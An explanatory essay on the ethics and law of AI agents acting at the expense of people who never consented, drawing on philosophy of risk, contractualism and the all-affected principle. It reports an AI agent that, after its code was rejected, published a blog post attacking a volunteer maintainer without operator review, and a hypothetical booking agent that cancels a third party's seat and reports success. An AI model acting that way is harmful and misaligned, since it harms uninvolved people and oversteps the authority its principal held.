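# When AI Decisions Affect People Who Never Agreed: Consent, Standing and Public Participation

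## What does it mean to delegate a decision to AI at other people's expense?

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system decide or act without a person approving each step. People do this when they have a software agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that can send messages, fill in forms and spend money) run their errands. A government office does it when it lets software decide who gets a benefit. The delegator is whoever hands over the decision, and the provider is the company that supplies the system. These two have usually agreed to something, even if only by clicking a button, but the consequences often fall on people who agreed to nothing. This raises ethical and legal questions about whether anyone had to ask those people first and what they can do afterwards.

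*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives a one-sentence hypothetical example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. To extend the example, suppose Ana holds a single reservation for herself and Ben, and tells her agent to move her to a cheaper flight. The airline's system does not allow the reservation to be split, so the agent cancels all of it, rebooks Ana and reports success. Ana is the delegator. Ben is a third party, meaning someone who bears the consequences and is neither the delegator nor the provider. He is also a decision subject, because the agent made a decision about him that took away his seat. His mother, who took the day off to meet his plane, is a third party too, but she is a bystander, like a pedestrian near a driverless car, because the agent decided nothing about her.

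Ana's account technically allowed the agent to cancel both seats, but Shi and DiFranzo point out that access to a customer account does not give authority over every traveller on it.

### Who chooses, who gains and who could have refused

Ana's errand is the most familiar kind of delegation, in which a user's own agent acts in the world. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a real case from February 2026. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month, closed a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Its anonymous operator later came forward and called it a social experiment. In an account quoted in Shambaugh's follow-up, the operator said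 they usually told the agent "you respond, dont ask me" when someone commented on its work, and that they did not review the post before it was published. The agent kept running for another six days.

The operator chose to run the experiment and got whatever it yielded, while a stranger was harmed. The stranger could refuse the agent's code, and did, but he had no comparable chance to refuse the post. No provider was well placed to step in either, because the operator switched between models from several companies and none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the post on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. In the last two cases, a person attacked someone with or without a tool, and the ethics of delegation adds little.

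Day to day, such agents mostly waste other people's time. Maintainers of small projects told Axios, in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), that they feared a flood of automated submissions they lack the staff to check. Even an agent that behaves well can leave others worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps one user in a grid world shared with a second person. The bystander lost some ability to act in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and capability. A range that wide from a toy world doesn't show how often this happens in offices or homes, but the mechanism is more likely to carry over. The assistant keeps picking actions that widen its user's options, and some of those actions narrow somebody else's. Agents can also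 leak bystanders' information. *Delegation Rights* (2026) notes that an agent working inside a closed social network handles material from people who never delegated anything.

Organisations differ in that they often already hold power over the people their decisions affect. A benefits agency chooses the system, usually with a supplier's help, and saves staff time. Claimants may also gain if the software applies the rules more consistently than caseworkers did, but they bear the consequences of its errors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe a system that assessed who should get a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none for an amputee. That person could have refused the assessment only by not applying for care. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*,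 count consent as voluntary only where the person has reasonable alternatives, and a claimant has no other welfare office to go to. They add that poor and marginalised people tend to have the fewest alternatives. These systems also affect bystanders. When police use software to choose which streets to patrol, everyone who lives there feels the result, including people who appear in no database.

A developer that builds or releases a powerful system is a less clear case of delegation, because it may not hand over any particular decision. But it determines what millions of other people can delegate and how reliably the system will behave when they do. Stone and Mittelstadt would hold it to the same standard as other delegators, since their account covers anyone whose choices about design, deployment or use substantially affect other people's interests. The company's management makes the choice,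 and the company and its customers benefit first, though the wider public may benefit later. If criminals can misuse the system, or if it acts in ways nobody intended, everyone is at risk, including people who have never used it. None of them could have refused unless a government had the power to block the release. Sometimes the developer cannot reverse the release. Shambaugh writes that the software behind MJ Rathbun was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central actor could shut it down.

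### Four questions about one cancelled seat

Cancelling Ben's seat raises four questions that need separate answers: whether it was a good decision, whether Ana had the right to let software make it, whether anyone must pay him, and whether he can get someone to look at it again. People tend to argue about these as if one answer would do for all four.

Even if the agent had helped Ben by moving him to an earlier, cheaper flight, he could still object that nobody asked him. That objection concerns legitimacy, or whether it is morally permissible for one party to hold and use power over another, which is a separate question from whether the outcome is good. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a gifted investor who cares about a friend who is wasting money. The investor would manage the friend's savings far better, but has no right to manage them. Drawing on the philosopher Seth Lazar,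 they distinguish who holds power from how they use it and for what ends. A system's accuracy, efficiency and fairness bear on how power is used, but not on who holds it.

Not every philosopher accepts that separation. On a view that Stone and Mittelstadt attribute to Joseph Raz among others, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. A good enough booking agent's results might then make its authority legitimate. This view is somewhat attractive where the stakes are impersonal. Few people mind who times the traffic lights, as long as the traffic moves. It is much less attractive in Ben's case, because he would lose the say over his own journey to whoever owned the best software.

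Legitimacy does not guarantee that a delegator will decide well, and its absence does not make every act wrong. Apartheid South Africa, in Stone and Mittelstadt's example, was an illegitimate regime but still had good reason to enforce its law against murder. Public approval does not settle either question, since Enron and Volkswagen both looked respectable until their misconduct came out. Many delegators also need no new permission, because a lender or employer acting under existing law may already have a legitimate power to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that this power carries over when a system is introduced, unless the system changes who holds the power or what it amounts to. Whether automation alone can do that is disputed. But a complaint about legitimacy and a complaint about the quality of decisions need separate answers. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out, evening out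 the error rates of facial analysis between racial groups does not answer someone who objects to its use for oppression.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is a separate question. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements of English law on new technology, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Whittaker's summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, though a court may not count a lost seat as the right sort of harm. The developer of a general-purpose model will mostly not be liable for uses it could not foresee. The statement leaves out public authorities' use of AI, so it does not cover the benefits claimant's case.

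A human agent can also be made to pay for a loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is told to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery and spends $150. If the extra spending fell outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50, and knowing this keeps agents careful. Software has no money and cannot be deterred by penalties, so the loss must either go to a person or company behind it or stay with the victim. Even full payment would not settle whether the decision was legitimate, since compensating Ben for the seat does not show that Ana was entitled to risk it.

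The remaining question is contestability, which means whether affected people can make someone review a decision and put it right. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public research papers and documents on AI agents. Thirty clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general proposal about contestable design, unconnected to any working agent. Another 28 mentioned a way to do so without enough detail to follow it. A single researcher did most of the coding, and a company may have a complaints process that a paper doesn't mention. Still, the gap is large, and it would matter to someone like Ben, who may not know that an agent cancelled his seat and has no reference number to quote if he finds out.

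Consent and voice come before the decision, while challenge comes after it. If an action requires someone's consent, it may not go ahead unless they agree, so they have the power to refuse. Voice is a right to be informed and heard, without that power. Ben has a right of consent if Ana's agent must wait for his agreement before cancelling, but only voice if the agent must read his objections and may then cancel anyway. An organisation can offer voice to a whole city, but it could hardly function if every resident had a veto.

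### What the user's agreement covers

Ana did consent to her provider's terms of service. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, make the user responsible for all actions the service takes on the user's behalf. The user also warrants having the rights and permissions that the provider needs to supply the service. That warranty is a promise to the provider, and it does not give Ana Ben's permission if she never had it. It helps settle whether she or the provider bears a loss, but Ben is not a party to their contract. If Ben had once told her to handle the bookings for both of them, she would have had authority from him.

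American courts treat it as obvious that a contract binds only the parties to it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), a restaurant chain that required its employees to take disputes to private arbitration fired one of them, Eric Baker, after he had a seizure. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and the company tried to hold the commission to Baker's agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, partly because a statute gave the commission its own power to sue, and partly because, in a line that the State Bar of Michigan quotes, "a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

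This rule keeps Ben from losing rights through Ana's click, but it doesn't give him a remedy. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), someone outside the contract gets redress, "if at all, by the common law", meaning doctrines such as negligence that judges have developed case by case.

Amazon, a far larger third party than Ben, has also gone to court over an agent it did not want. It sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon's site for customers who ask it to. In March 2026 a district judge found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even if the customers had given permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed this on 4 August. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports, so the customer was the one who had accessed Amazon's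 computers. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It is preliminary, covers only anti-hacking statutes, and relied on the traffic passing through the customer's own machine. The court attributed the access to the person who delegated the task, but it did not hold that this person's permission overrides everyone else's objections, and Amazon can still bring claims in contract or tort.

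### Why environmental law is the natural comparison

Economists call a harm to people outside a transaction an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the word to AI agents, whose purchase orders can cut a rival's revenue or, if the item is safety-critical, raise the risk to workers. Neither the rival nor the workers had any part in the delegation. The usual remedies are regulation before the harm and liability after it, and environmental law has long used both. Factory smoke spreads small harms over many people who have no contract with the factory, and officials must decide before anyone knows the full effects. Many countries therefore require a study of a large project's effects, and some chance for the public to comment, before they approve it.

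The comparison may not hold in several respects. A factory has a site, so officials know roughly who will be affected, whereas an agent's third parties could be anywhere. Causes are also harder to trace. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a bad order results jointly from a seller's web page, the search step that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the authority to buy and a review cycle that let the order repeat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes multiplying the probability of failure by the exposure, the agent's authority and the propagation of the error, then adding up the result for every party the action reaches. Propagation distinguishes the agent from a clerk, because a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. There is also less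 time for consultation, since officials can hold a hearing before they approve a dam, but the seat is gone within a minute of Ana's instruction.

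## Whose agreement does a risky decision need?

When Ana told her agent to change the booking, she exposed Ben to a chance of harm. Philosophers call this imposing a risk, and they disagree about whether it wrongs anyone by itself. If the agent had moved Ana and left Ben's seat alone, Ben would have lost nothing, and it isn't obvious that he would have had a complaint. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives a reason to think he would. On his view, everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed by others to risks of damage, for instance to their health or property. "Prima facie" means that the right holds unless something overrides it, so anyone who exposes another person to a risk owes a justification for doing so.

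In a Russian roulette example from Smith (2024), *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head while B sleeps, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Almost everyone would say that A wronged B, even though B came to no harm. A passer-by could rightly have used force to stop A, and a court could punish A afterwards.

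Now suppose that A makes toast, with a chance of perhaps one in billions that the toaster starts a fire and kills B next door. If B has a right against every risk, A needs B's permission to make toast. As Hansson describes it, if actual consent were the test, you could veto my driving in your town, I could veto the coal you burn to heat your house, and we would all live in "a society of stalemates". This is the paralysis problem, and much of the philosophy of risk is an attempt to solve it without excusing the roulette player.

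One alternative is to set rights aside and add up costs and benefits, as conventional risk analysis does. Hansson objects that this lets one person's gain cancel another person's danger. A polluting factory may enrich Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear the entire health risk. He also describes a gas leak that only one repairman can stop. If the repairman goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the plant vents the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, which comes to ten expected deaths. Adding up the risks favours sending the repairman in. Hansson thinks a rational person could reject that choice because it is unfair to one man. Many readers will still prefer it because ten expected deaths is so much worse. But most of them would also think it matters a great deal whether the repairman volunteered, which the calculation leaves out.

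### Ten expected deaths and ten million small complaints

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) gives a cleaner version of the problem. He imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Parts occasionally fall off aircraft, and each of these people has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris. In the main version, the victim is an Amish farmer called Jeb, who loses an arm. Endörfer later considers the harder case in which Jeb dies.

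The expected number of deaths is ten. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000, so whoever permits the flights can be almost certain that someone will die. Yet each resident's chance of death is at most one in a million. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for a risk of death too small to worry about are one in 100,000 and one in a million. A regulator who considered each resident's risk separately would probably permit the flights.

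But passengers are certain to lose something if the flights stop. That loss looks large compared with a resident's tiny chance of dying, but trivial compared with a farmer's death.

### Thresholds and compensation

The simplest way to keep the right is to limit it to risks above some probability, say one in 500,000. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that believers in natural rights could not adopt such a limit, because they hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If they accept no minimum size for certain harms, it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability for uncertain ones.

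Smith discusses two cases in which a threshold gives the wrong answer. In the first, someone puts a bullet in one of 100,000 six-shooters, picks a gun at random, spins the cylinder and fires at B. The chance of a death is one in 600,000, which is under the limit, but the act is still monstrous. In the second, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man has toxic waste to dump. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance, and the odds that at least one of them is harmed are nearly two in three. A threshold set between one in a thousand and one in a million would forbid the pond and permit the river. Anyone who can spread a danger over enough people can pass such a test, so it is a poor test for technologies whose errors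 expose millions of people to a small risk each.

McCarthy's own answer is to keep the right against every risk, however small, but deny that it is absolute. A sick man who would otherwise die may take a stranger's medicine, even though this infringes the stranger's rights. Similarly, drivers may infringe pedestrians' rights if they have good enough reasons. This handles the river case well, because the polluter now infringes a million people's rights instead of one person's. It handles the toast case badly, because if wanting toast is reason enough to infringe a neighbour's rights, then rights aren't worth much. Philosophers call this complaint the cheapening of rights.

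McCarthy also has to explain why the low-risk roulette player is worse than the man at the toaster, and he points to intention, because the player means to endanger B. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play low-risk roulette on B in return for a slice of toast. This man wants only the toast, yet he is hardly any better than the first player. Smith suggests separating two ideas of risk, one based on how probable a harm is and the other on what normally happens. For example, a toaster fire calls for an explanation, such as a wiring fault, while a shot from a randomly chosen revolver calls for none beyond bad luck. A machine with a known error rate might then be more like the revolvers than the toaster.

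Compensation is the other traditional way to justify imposing a risk on people without their consent. Nozick counts a person as fully compensated when the payment leaves them no worse off than if the act had never happened. This works well for some losses. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) gives the example of someone who may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she could replace it, but not if the book is a signed first edition or she is broke. Compensation doesn't work at all for death. Even where money would fully make up for the harm, paying isn't always enough. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at strangers' legs, provided that they cover the damage. Such a rule would let people pay strangers instead of asking for their consent.

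*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) finds serious practical problems in each strategy. One could be that, if every infringement creates a debt, A owes the neighbours something for each slice of toast. Holm concludes that paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold.

Compensation may be more useful for limiting the risks people impose on others than for justifying them. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to risk even a harm that is reparable in principle if the damage would exceed what anyone could realistically repair. By that standard, an anonymous operator with no money or insurance should risk very little, however careful he is.

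### Exchanging risks

Hansson's own solution is to judge risks together rather than one at a time. He reaches it by testing rules and revising each one that fails. A rule that permits any risk outweighed by a greater benefit to somebody lets the factory poison its neighbours. A rule that requires a greater benefit to the person at risk would ban cars, because other people's driving endangers me without benefiting me. But I do gain from a practice in which we all may drive and all face the danger, so the rule can allow people to exchange the same risk. It can also allow them to exchange different risks. If I live near a factory whose product you use, and you live near one whose product I use, we both gain overall.

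The rule still allows exploitation. Suppose one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort. The rule would permit this because everyone gains. Hansson therefore adds that people may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

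Under this rule, the person who creates the risk must explain why Jeb in particular may be put in danger, including what he gets in return, as well as show that air travel is worth a few deaths. Jeb may benefit a good deal from the wider economy even though he never flies. But nobody keeps the records that would settle this, so Steigleder doubts that anyone can tell whether the risks people impose on each other balance out. Hansson calls the rule preliminary. It also drops the original right's suggestion that others had to ask Jeb, because it entitles him only to a fair deal, which others can arrange without asking him.

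Steigleder tries to say which risks people may take without asking. He reasons that banning all risky acts would wrong the people who want to act, and permitting them all would wrong the people in danger, so he sorts risks by whether a ban or permission would be worse. Freedom risks, or F-risks, are generally allowed. They include acts that normally do no harm, provided that any harm they occasionally do is moderate and temporary, or that the agent can and will fully compensate for it. They also include acts that could kill an individual, as long as the agent can control the danger and does. In Steigleder's example, a driver who follows the rules and pays attention can be confident of not hitting a pedestrian who does the same, but a careless driver imposes risks that are forbidden.

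Everything else is a risk to well-being, or W-risk, and needs a special reason. That includes any danger that could harm a great many people at once, even if it seems under control. The reason may be that the people at risk have given their informed and voluntary agreement, or that there is an emergency in which someone's more basic rights are at stake. The risk may also belong to a practice that protects everyone from something worse, as long as the community insures anyone who is harmed.

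Steigleder's scheme matches ordinary judgement better than a single number does, because it takes into account what sort of harm might follow and who could prevent it. But it depends heavily on words like "moderate" and "controllable", and he accepts that societies may draw the lines differently. The classification of driving, for example, depends on how these words are defined, because each careful driver is in control, yet anyone can predict that traffic will kill people next year. Falling debris is probably a W-risk on his account, so Jeb's case depends on whether air travel protects people like him from something worse and whether anyone has insured him.

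### Justifying the risk to each person

Under contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one by one instead of adding them together. In Endörfer's illustration, nobody may kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs. The theory therefore seems well suited to protecting the few from the many. In cases of risk, however, its supporters disagree about when to measure the complaint.

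Ex ante contractualists measure each person's complaint before anyone knows who will be hit. Each resident's complaint is then discounted to reflect a one-in-a-million chance of being hit, while each passenger would lose a real benefit if the flights stopped, so the planes may fly. Ex post contractualists say that since somebody will almost certainly be hit, that person's complaint should count in full now, even though nobody knows who it will be. On that view, the complaint on the residents' side outweighs the passengers' complaints.

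Endörfer challenges the ex ante view with an example about compensation. If $500,000 would fully make up for a lost arm, an airline could promise that sum to anyone its debris injures, or it could pay every resident fifty cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The two offers are worth the same to a resident who cares only about expected value, and with ten million residents each has an expected cost of $5 million. If the airline raises the advance payment to a dollar, such a resident should prefer it. But if the debris then hits Jeb, he loses an arm and has received only a dollar. Endörfer calls that result callous, and it is hard to disagree.

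Ex ante contractualists can reply that real people dislike risk and would insist on the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would still persuade them, and he mentions $10,000. Paying everyone that much would cost $100 billion. He expects the burden to be slight once enough people share it, but even 100 million passengers would have to pay $1,000 each, and they could reasonably object. So dislike of risk may help the ex ante side more than he allows. It doesn't fully save the theory, because many people would probably accept ten dollars, and the objection still applies in their case.

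Under the ex post view, Jeb is well protected if he loses an arm, since the flights may continue only as long as the airline compensates him in full. If he dies, no payment is enough, and the flights must stop unless stopping them would cause more deaths. Ambulances may speed for the same reason. If their speeding is expected to kill one person and save two, the complaints on each side are equally serious, so it is permissible to save the greater number. Endörfer accepts that less urgent activities may not be permissible, and writes that perhaps nobody should route planes over homes or set speed limits that are almost certain to cause deaths.

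That is a lot to give up, and, more oddly, whether the flights are allowed depends on how many people the decision covers. For a village of a thousand people, the chance of even one death from debris is about one in a thousand, so no death is foreseeable and the village may approve the flights. Ten thousand such villages could each approve them, and together they would bring about the same ten deaths that rule out a single national decision to allow them. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a middle way that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

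Philosophers sometimes say that theories of this kind rest on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that any such agreement exists. Cautious people and gamblers use different rules for choosing under uncertainty, and if a theorist assumes that everyone uses the same rule, that rule determines the result and the agreement adds nothing. Hypothetical consent also leaves out the power to refuse. A contractualist may tell Jeb that his objection to flights over his farm is unreasonable, and that may be a good justification for the flights even though he hasn't agreed to them.

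### From a veto to a vote

None of these proposals gives Jeb a veto over ordinary risks, and all of them leave a lot to judgement, including what counts as a fair share or enough insurance. People disagree about those things, so somebody has to decide, and Jeb might reasonably want to help decide.

A maxim of Roman law held that "what touches all must be approved by all". Taken literally, that requires everyone's consent. Its modern descendant, the all-affected principle, requires only that everyone affected by a decision be able to influence it. Usually that means a vote, which gives people more power than a chance to be heard, because it counts towards the result, but less than a right to refuse consent, because they can be outvoted. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces current use of the idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments in 1970.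 Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle anyone would find for deciding whom to include, but he immediately listed its problems. He quoted a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a law binds. A state generally knows who its subjects are, so this principle looks much tidier, but Goodin (2024) points out in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* that states also make laws for foreigners abroad. A state may claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits its money or plans terrorism, so on this principle many foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws.

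The all-subjected principle also leaves out many people whom decisions affect. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that it ignores all the ways in which people's lives depend on decisions that don't legally bind them. A benefits claimant is subject to the agency's rules, but someone living beside a factory is not subject to its production schedule, and Ben's mother is not subject to Ana. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected, which would make the all-subjected principle part of the wider all-affected principle.

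Even people who accept the all-affected principle disagree about how much say each person should get. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that a person's vote should count for more the more they have at stake in the decision. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal is supported by a different person, to whom it matters enormously, and opposed by the other two, to whom it matters very little. With equal votes, every proposal fails two to one, and nobody gets what they care about most. If the stakes are, say, six, one and one, weighted voting gives the most affected person three-quarters of the vote, and all three proposals pass. Angell and Huseby admit that real decisions are rarely this neat. They base their argument on the view that people should be able to direct their own lives, and they think people have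 less control over their lives when those who are barely affected get an equal vote.

Angell and Huseby reject two other alternatives to one equal vote per decision. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone in the world the same total voting power, to spread over whatever affects them. Angell and Huseby object that a French voter, who already helps to steer a powerful country, would then get less say over Australian border rules than a Swede whom those rules affect just as much. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give more weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. That could let someone barely affected by a decision outvote someone whose whole future depends on it. It would also build one theory of justice into the voting system before anyone had voted on that theory.

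Proportional votes could favour the rich, who own more and so have more at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that a small community about to lose the land it lives on may have a stronger claim than a billionaire with an investment there, because stakes are not measured by money. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. They also recognise that an official body would find it very hard to collect the data, and might invade people's privacy by doing so.

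Risk makes people's stakes even harder to measure. If Jeb's stake is his one-in-a-million chance of death, his vote has almost no weight. If his stake is his life, he and every other resident get heavily weighted votes, although nearly all of them will be unharmed. The two schools of contractualists disagree over the same question. Votes are also added together, which contractualists don't allow for complaints, so enough passengers with a small benefit each could outvote the people under the flight path. Proportional influence seems best suited to decisions whose effects are fairly certain and fall on identifiable people, such as closing a particular school.

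### Does everyone in the world get a say?

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build an incinerator. If it does, smoke will reach the villages downwind, and if it doesn't, the villagers will hardly notice. So whether the villagers are affected depends on what the town decides, which may depend on whether they vote. The natural solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But the town could have considered other options, which would have affected other people. In an influential 2007 article, Goodin followed this reasoning and concluded, as Fung and Gray report, that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, and that it defeats the principle's purpose, because a principle that includes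 everybody can't be used to draw the boundaries of an electorate.

A related objection concerns private life. Nozick imagined several suitors who want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects each of them deeply, but none should get a vote on it. In a 2024 chapter, Goodin responds to such cases by arguing that the all-affected principle concerns who should vote on the matters that people ought to settle by voting. Other principles, including respect for a private realm, determine what those matters are.

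Warren narrows the principle to effects on a person's essential interests, meaning the chance to develop their abilities and to govern their own life, together with others where necessary. The greater the effect on those interests, the stronger the person's claim to a say. The suitors have no claim, because giving them a say would take away the woman's control over her own life. Warren also points out that people can influence a decision without voting on it. They can protest, go to court, leave, or have an advocacy group speak for them, and a worldwide right to some of these is much easier to imagine than a worldwide ballot. These changes remove most of the principle's absurd results, but they don't tell the town which villagers to invite, since the villagers' essential interests are at stake only if the incinerator is built.

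Anna Stilz, whose criticisms Fung and Gray summarise, thinks giving people a say is often the wrong remedy. A minority such as the Navajo in the United States can have the vote but too few members to protect itself with it, so firm rights may serve it better. Giving outsiders a say can also prevent a community with shared priorities from running its own affairs. Many churches and universities govern themselves legitimately without anything close to equal votes.

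For these reasons some theorists put the principle to more modest uses. It can serve as what Fung and Gray call a tripwire, so that when a decision damages the important interests of someone who had no influence over it, there is reason to investigate. The investigation may find that the real problem was a denied right. The principle can also serve as a standard for judging and designing procedures, without being the ultimate justification for democracy. Neither use requires a full list of affected people beforehand, though with a tripwire, people may notice the problem only after the damage is done. Influence can also take weaker forms, such as a legal duty on the decision-maker to examine how a plan affects other people's interests.

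These weaker versions are easier to extend to companies, which Dahl's formula left out. Fung and Gray open with a novel, Neal Stephenson's *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and worsens in others, and nobody abroad has any lawful way to influence him. Several contributors to their volume apply the principle to real firms. Carol Gould uses it to argue that workers should manage the companies they work for. Terry Macdonald argues that people who live where a multinational operates should take part directly in regulating it, since their own governments are often more beholden to the company than to them. Thomas Christiano notes that markets tend to give the least power over the terms of a bargain to the people with most at stake, because they usually need the deal too much to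 walk away.

### When can a legislature agree on people's behalf?

For some risks, individual consent isn't possible. Steigleder's example is exhaust fumes. One car makes no relevant difference to anyone's health, but all the cars together make people ill, so it would be pointless for each driver to ask the neighbours' permission. Only common rules can control the danger, and in a democracy a legislature can make them. People then say that citizens have consented through their representatives.

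A legislature's approval is consent only in a loose sense. A citizen who voted for the losing side bears the same risk as everyone else and had no power to refuse, and a child had no vote. But a legislature has authority to settle questions that people disagree about and can't settle separately, so its decision can stand in for individual consent where separate refusals would stop everyone from acting. A statute can't replace consent where someone can ask each person and one person's refusal stops nobody else. For example, a law that licenses surgeons does not let them operate on a competent patient who says no.

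The legislature must also represent the people at risk. If Congress had approved the sulphur, that would have settled the matter for Americans at most. People abroad whose storms got worse would not have agreed. Representation is also not enough for a group that always loses the vote. Jeb's neighbours are a small minority in a nation of passengers, and if the majority simply outvotes them, it has only added up the benefits again. The terms have to be ones that the losers could accept as fair. Steigleder's conditions for risks that a society can't avoid help to clarify what that involves. Everyone's basic rights must be better protected with the practice than without it. Those who gain most should pay most into a common insurance. Those who bear most of the risk should be first in line for its benefits, and they or at least their descendants should have a way out of the exposed group.

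Approving a practice does not mean approving everything people do within it. Criminal courts sometimes convict the innocent, and Steigleder thinks a society that needs courts may accept this risk as long as the courts take precautions against it. He says much the same of financial markets. A modern economy needs them, but that doesn't excuse every gamble traders take with other people's livelihoods. By the same reasoning, a legislature that has never considered a particular danger has not accepted it on anyone's behalf, even if a broad statute permits the activity that creates it.

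Insurance fails when a disaster is big enough to bring down the insurer. Steigleder treats threats to whole systems, such as the climate or the power supply, as a separate class, and holds that governments should err on the side of too much protection against them, unless the protective measures could themselves be catastrophic. A legislature that accepts such a risk can't promise the people it harms that anyone will be able to compensate them.

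## Does it matter that an AI system makes the decision?

Ana could have lost Ben his seat without using software. She could have rung a travel agent, who might have misread the booking and cancelled both tickets. Companies have always acted through employees and contractors, and traffic lights have always controlled people's movements without their permission. Hansson and Steigleder ask who bears a danger and what those people get in return, and on their theories it makes little difference by itself whether a person or a program made the decision. If delegating to AI raises a problem of its own, something else must change when software takes a person's place. Perhaps different people end up with the power, or nobody can explain the decisions any more, or the software will do things that a person would have refused to do.

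### Power that changes hands

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a legitimate power remains legitimate when it is automated, unless its holder or the power itself changes. They think such changes happen often, because officials who want to automate usually need outside experts. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some American courts consult it before deciding whom to detain until trial. Judges have legal authority to make that decision, but Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, influences it through design choices without having that authority.

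The philosopher Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that before such tools existed, nobody could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through the legislature or the courts. Now Northpointe's chief executive could tell the engineers to use a different definition of fairness, and decisions might shift in dozens of places.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because governments use it inside systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion doesn't matter, since a new relationship of power needs its own justification. That seems right, but their argument isn't specific to AI. Consultants paid by a court in 1985 to draw up a points table on paper would have had the same unauthorised influence. And if the court's own statisticians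 wrote the program, under a statute that fixed the scoring rule, most of the complaint would disappear. Their objection is to outsourced policy-making, and AI matters because it makes that much more common.

Stone and Mittelstadt also ask what could make the new power legitimate. Consent rarely can, because people often don't know that a system is in use. John Rawls's idea of "public reason" requires power over citizens to rest on principles no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this can provide legitimacy either, because reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to stop one dangerous one. They put more hope in democratic authorisation. A legislature licenses insurers, requires them to hold capital, forbids discrimination and lets them set premiums within those limits. It could treat automated decisions the same way and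 leave the technical work to experts. No real democracy gives its citizens equal influence, so this kind of authorisation would confer legitimacy only to a degree.

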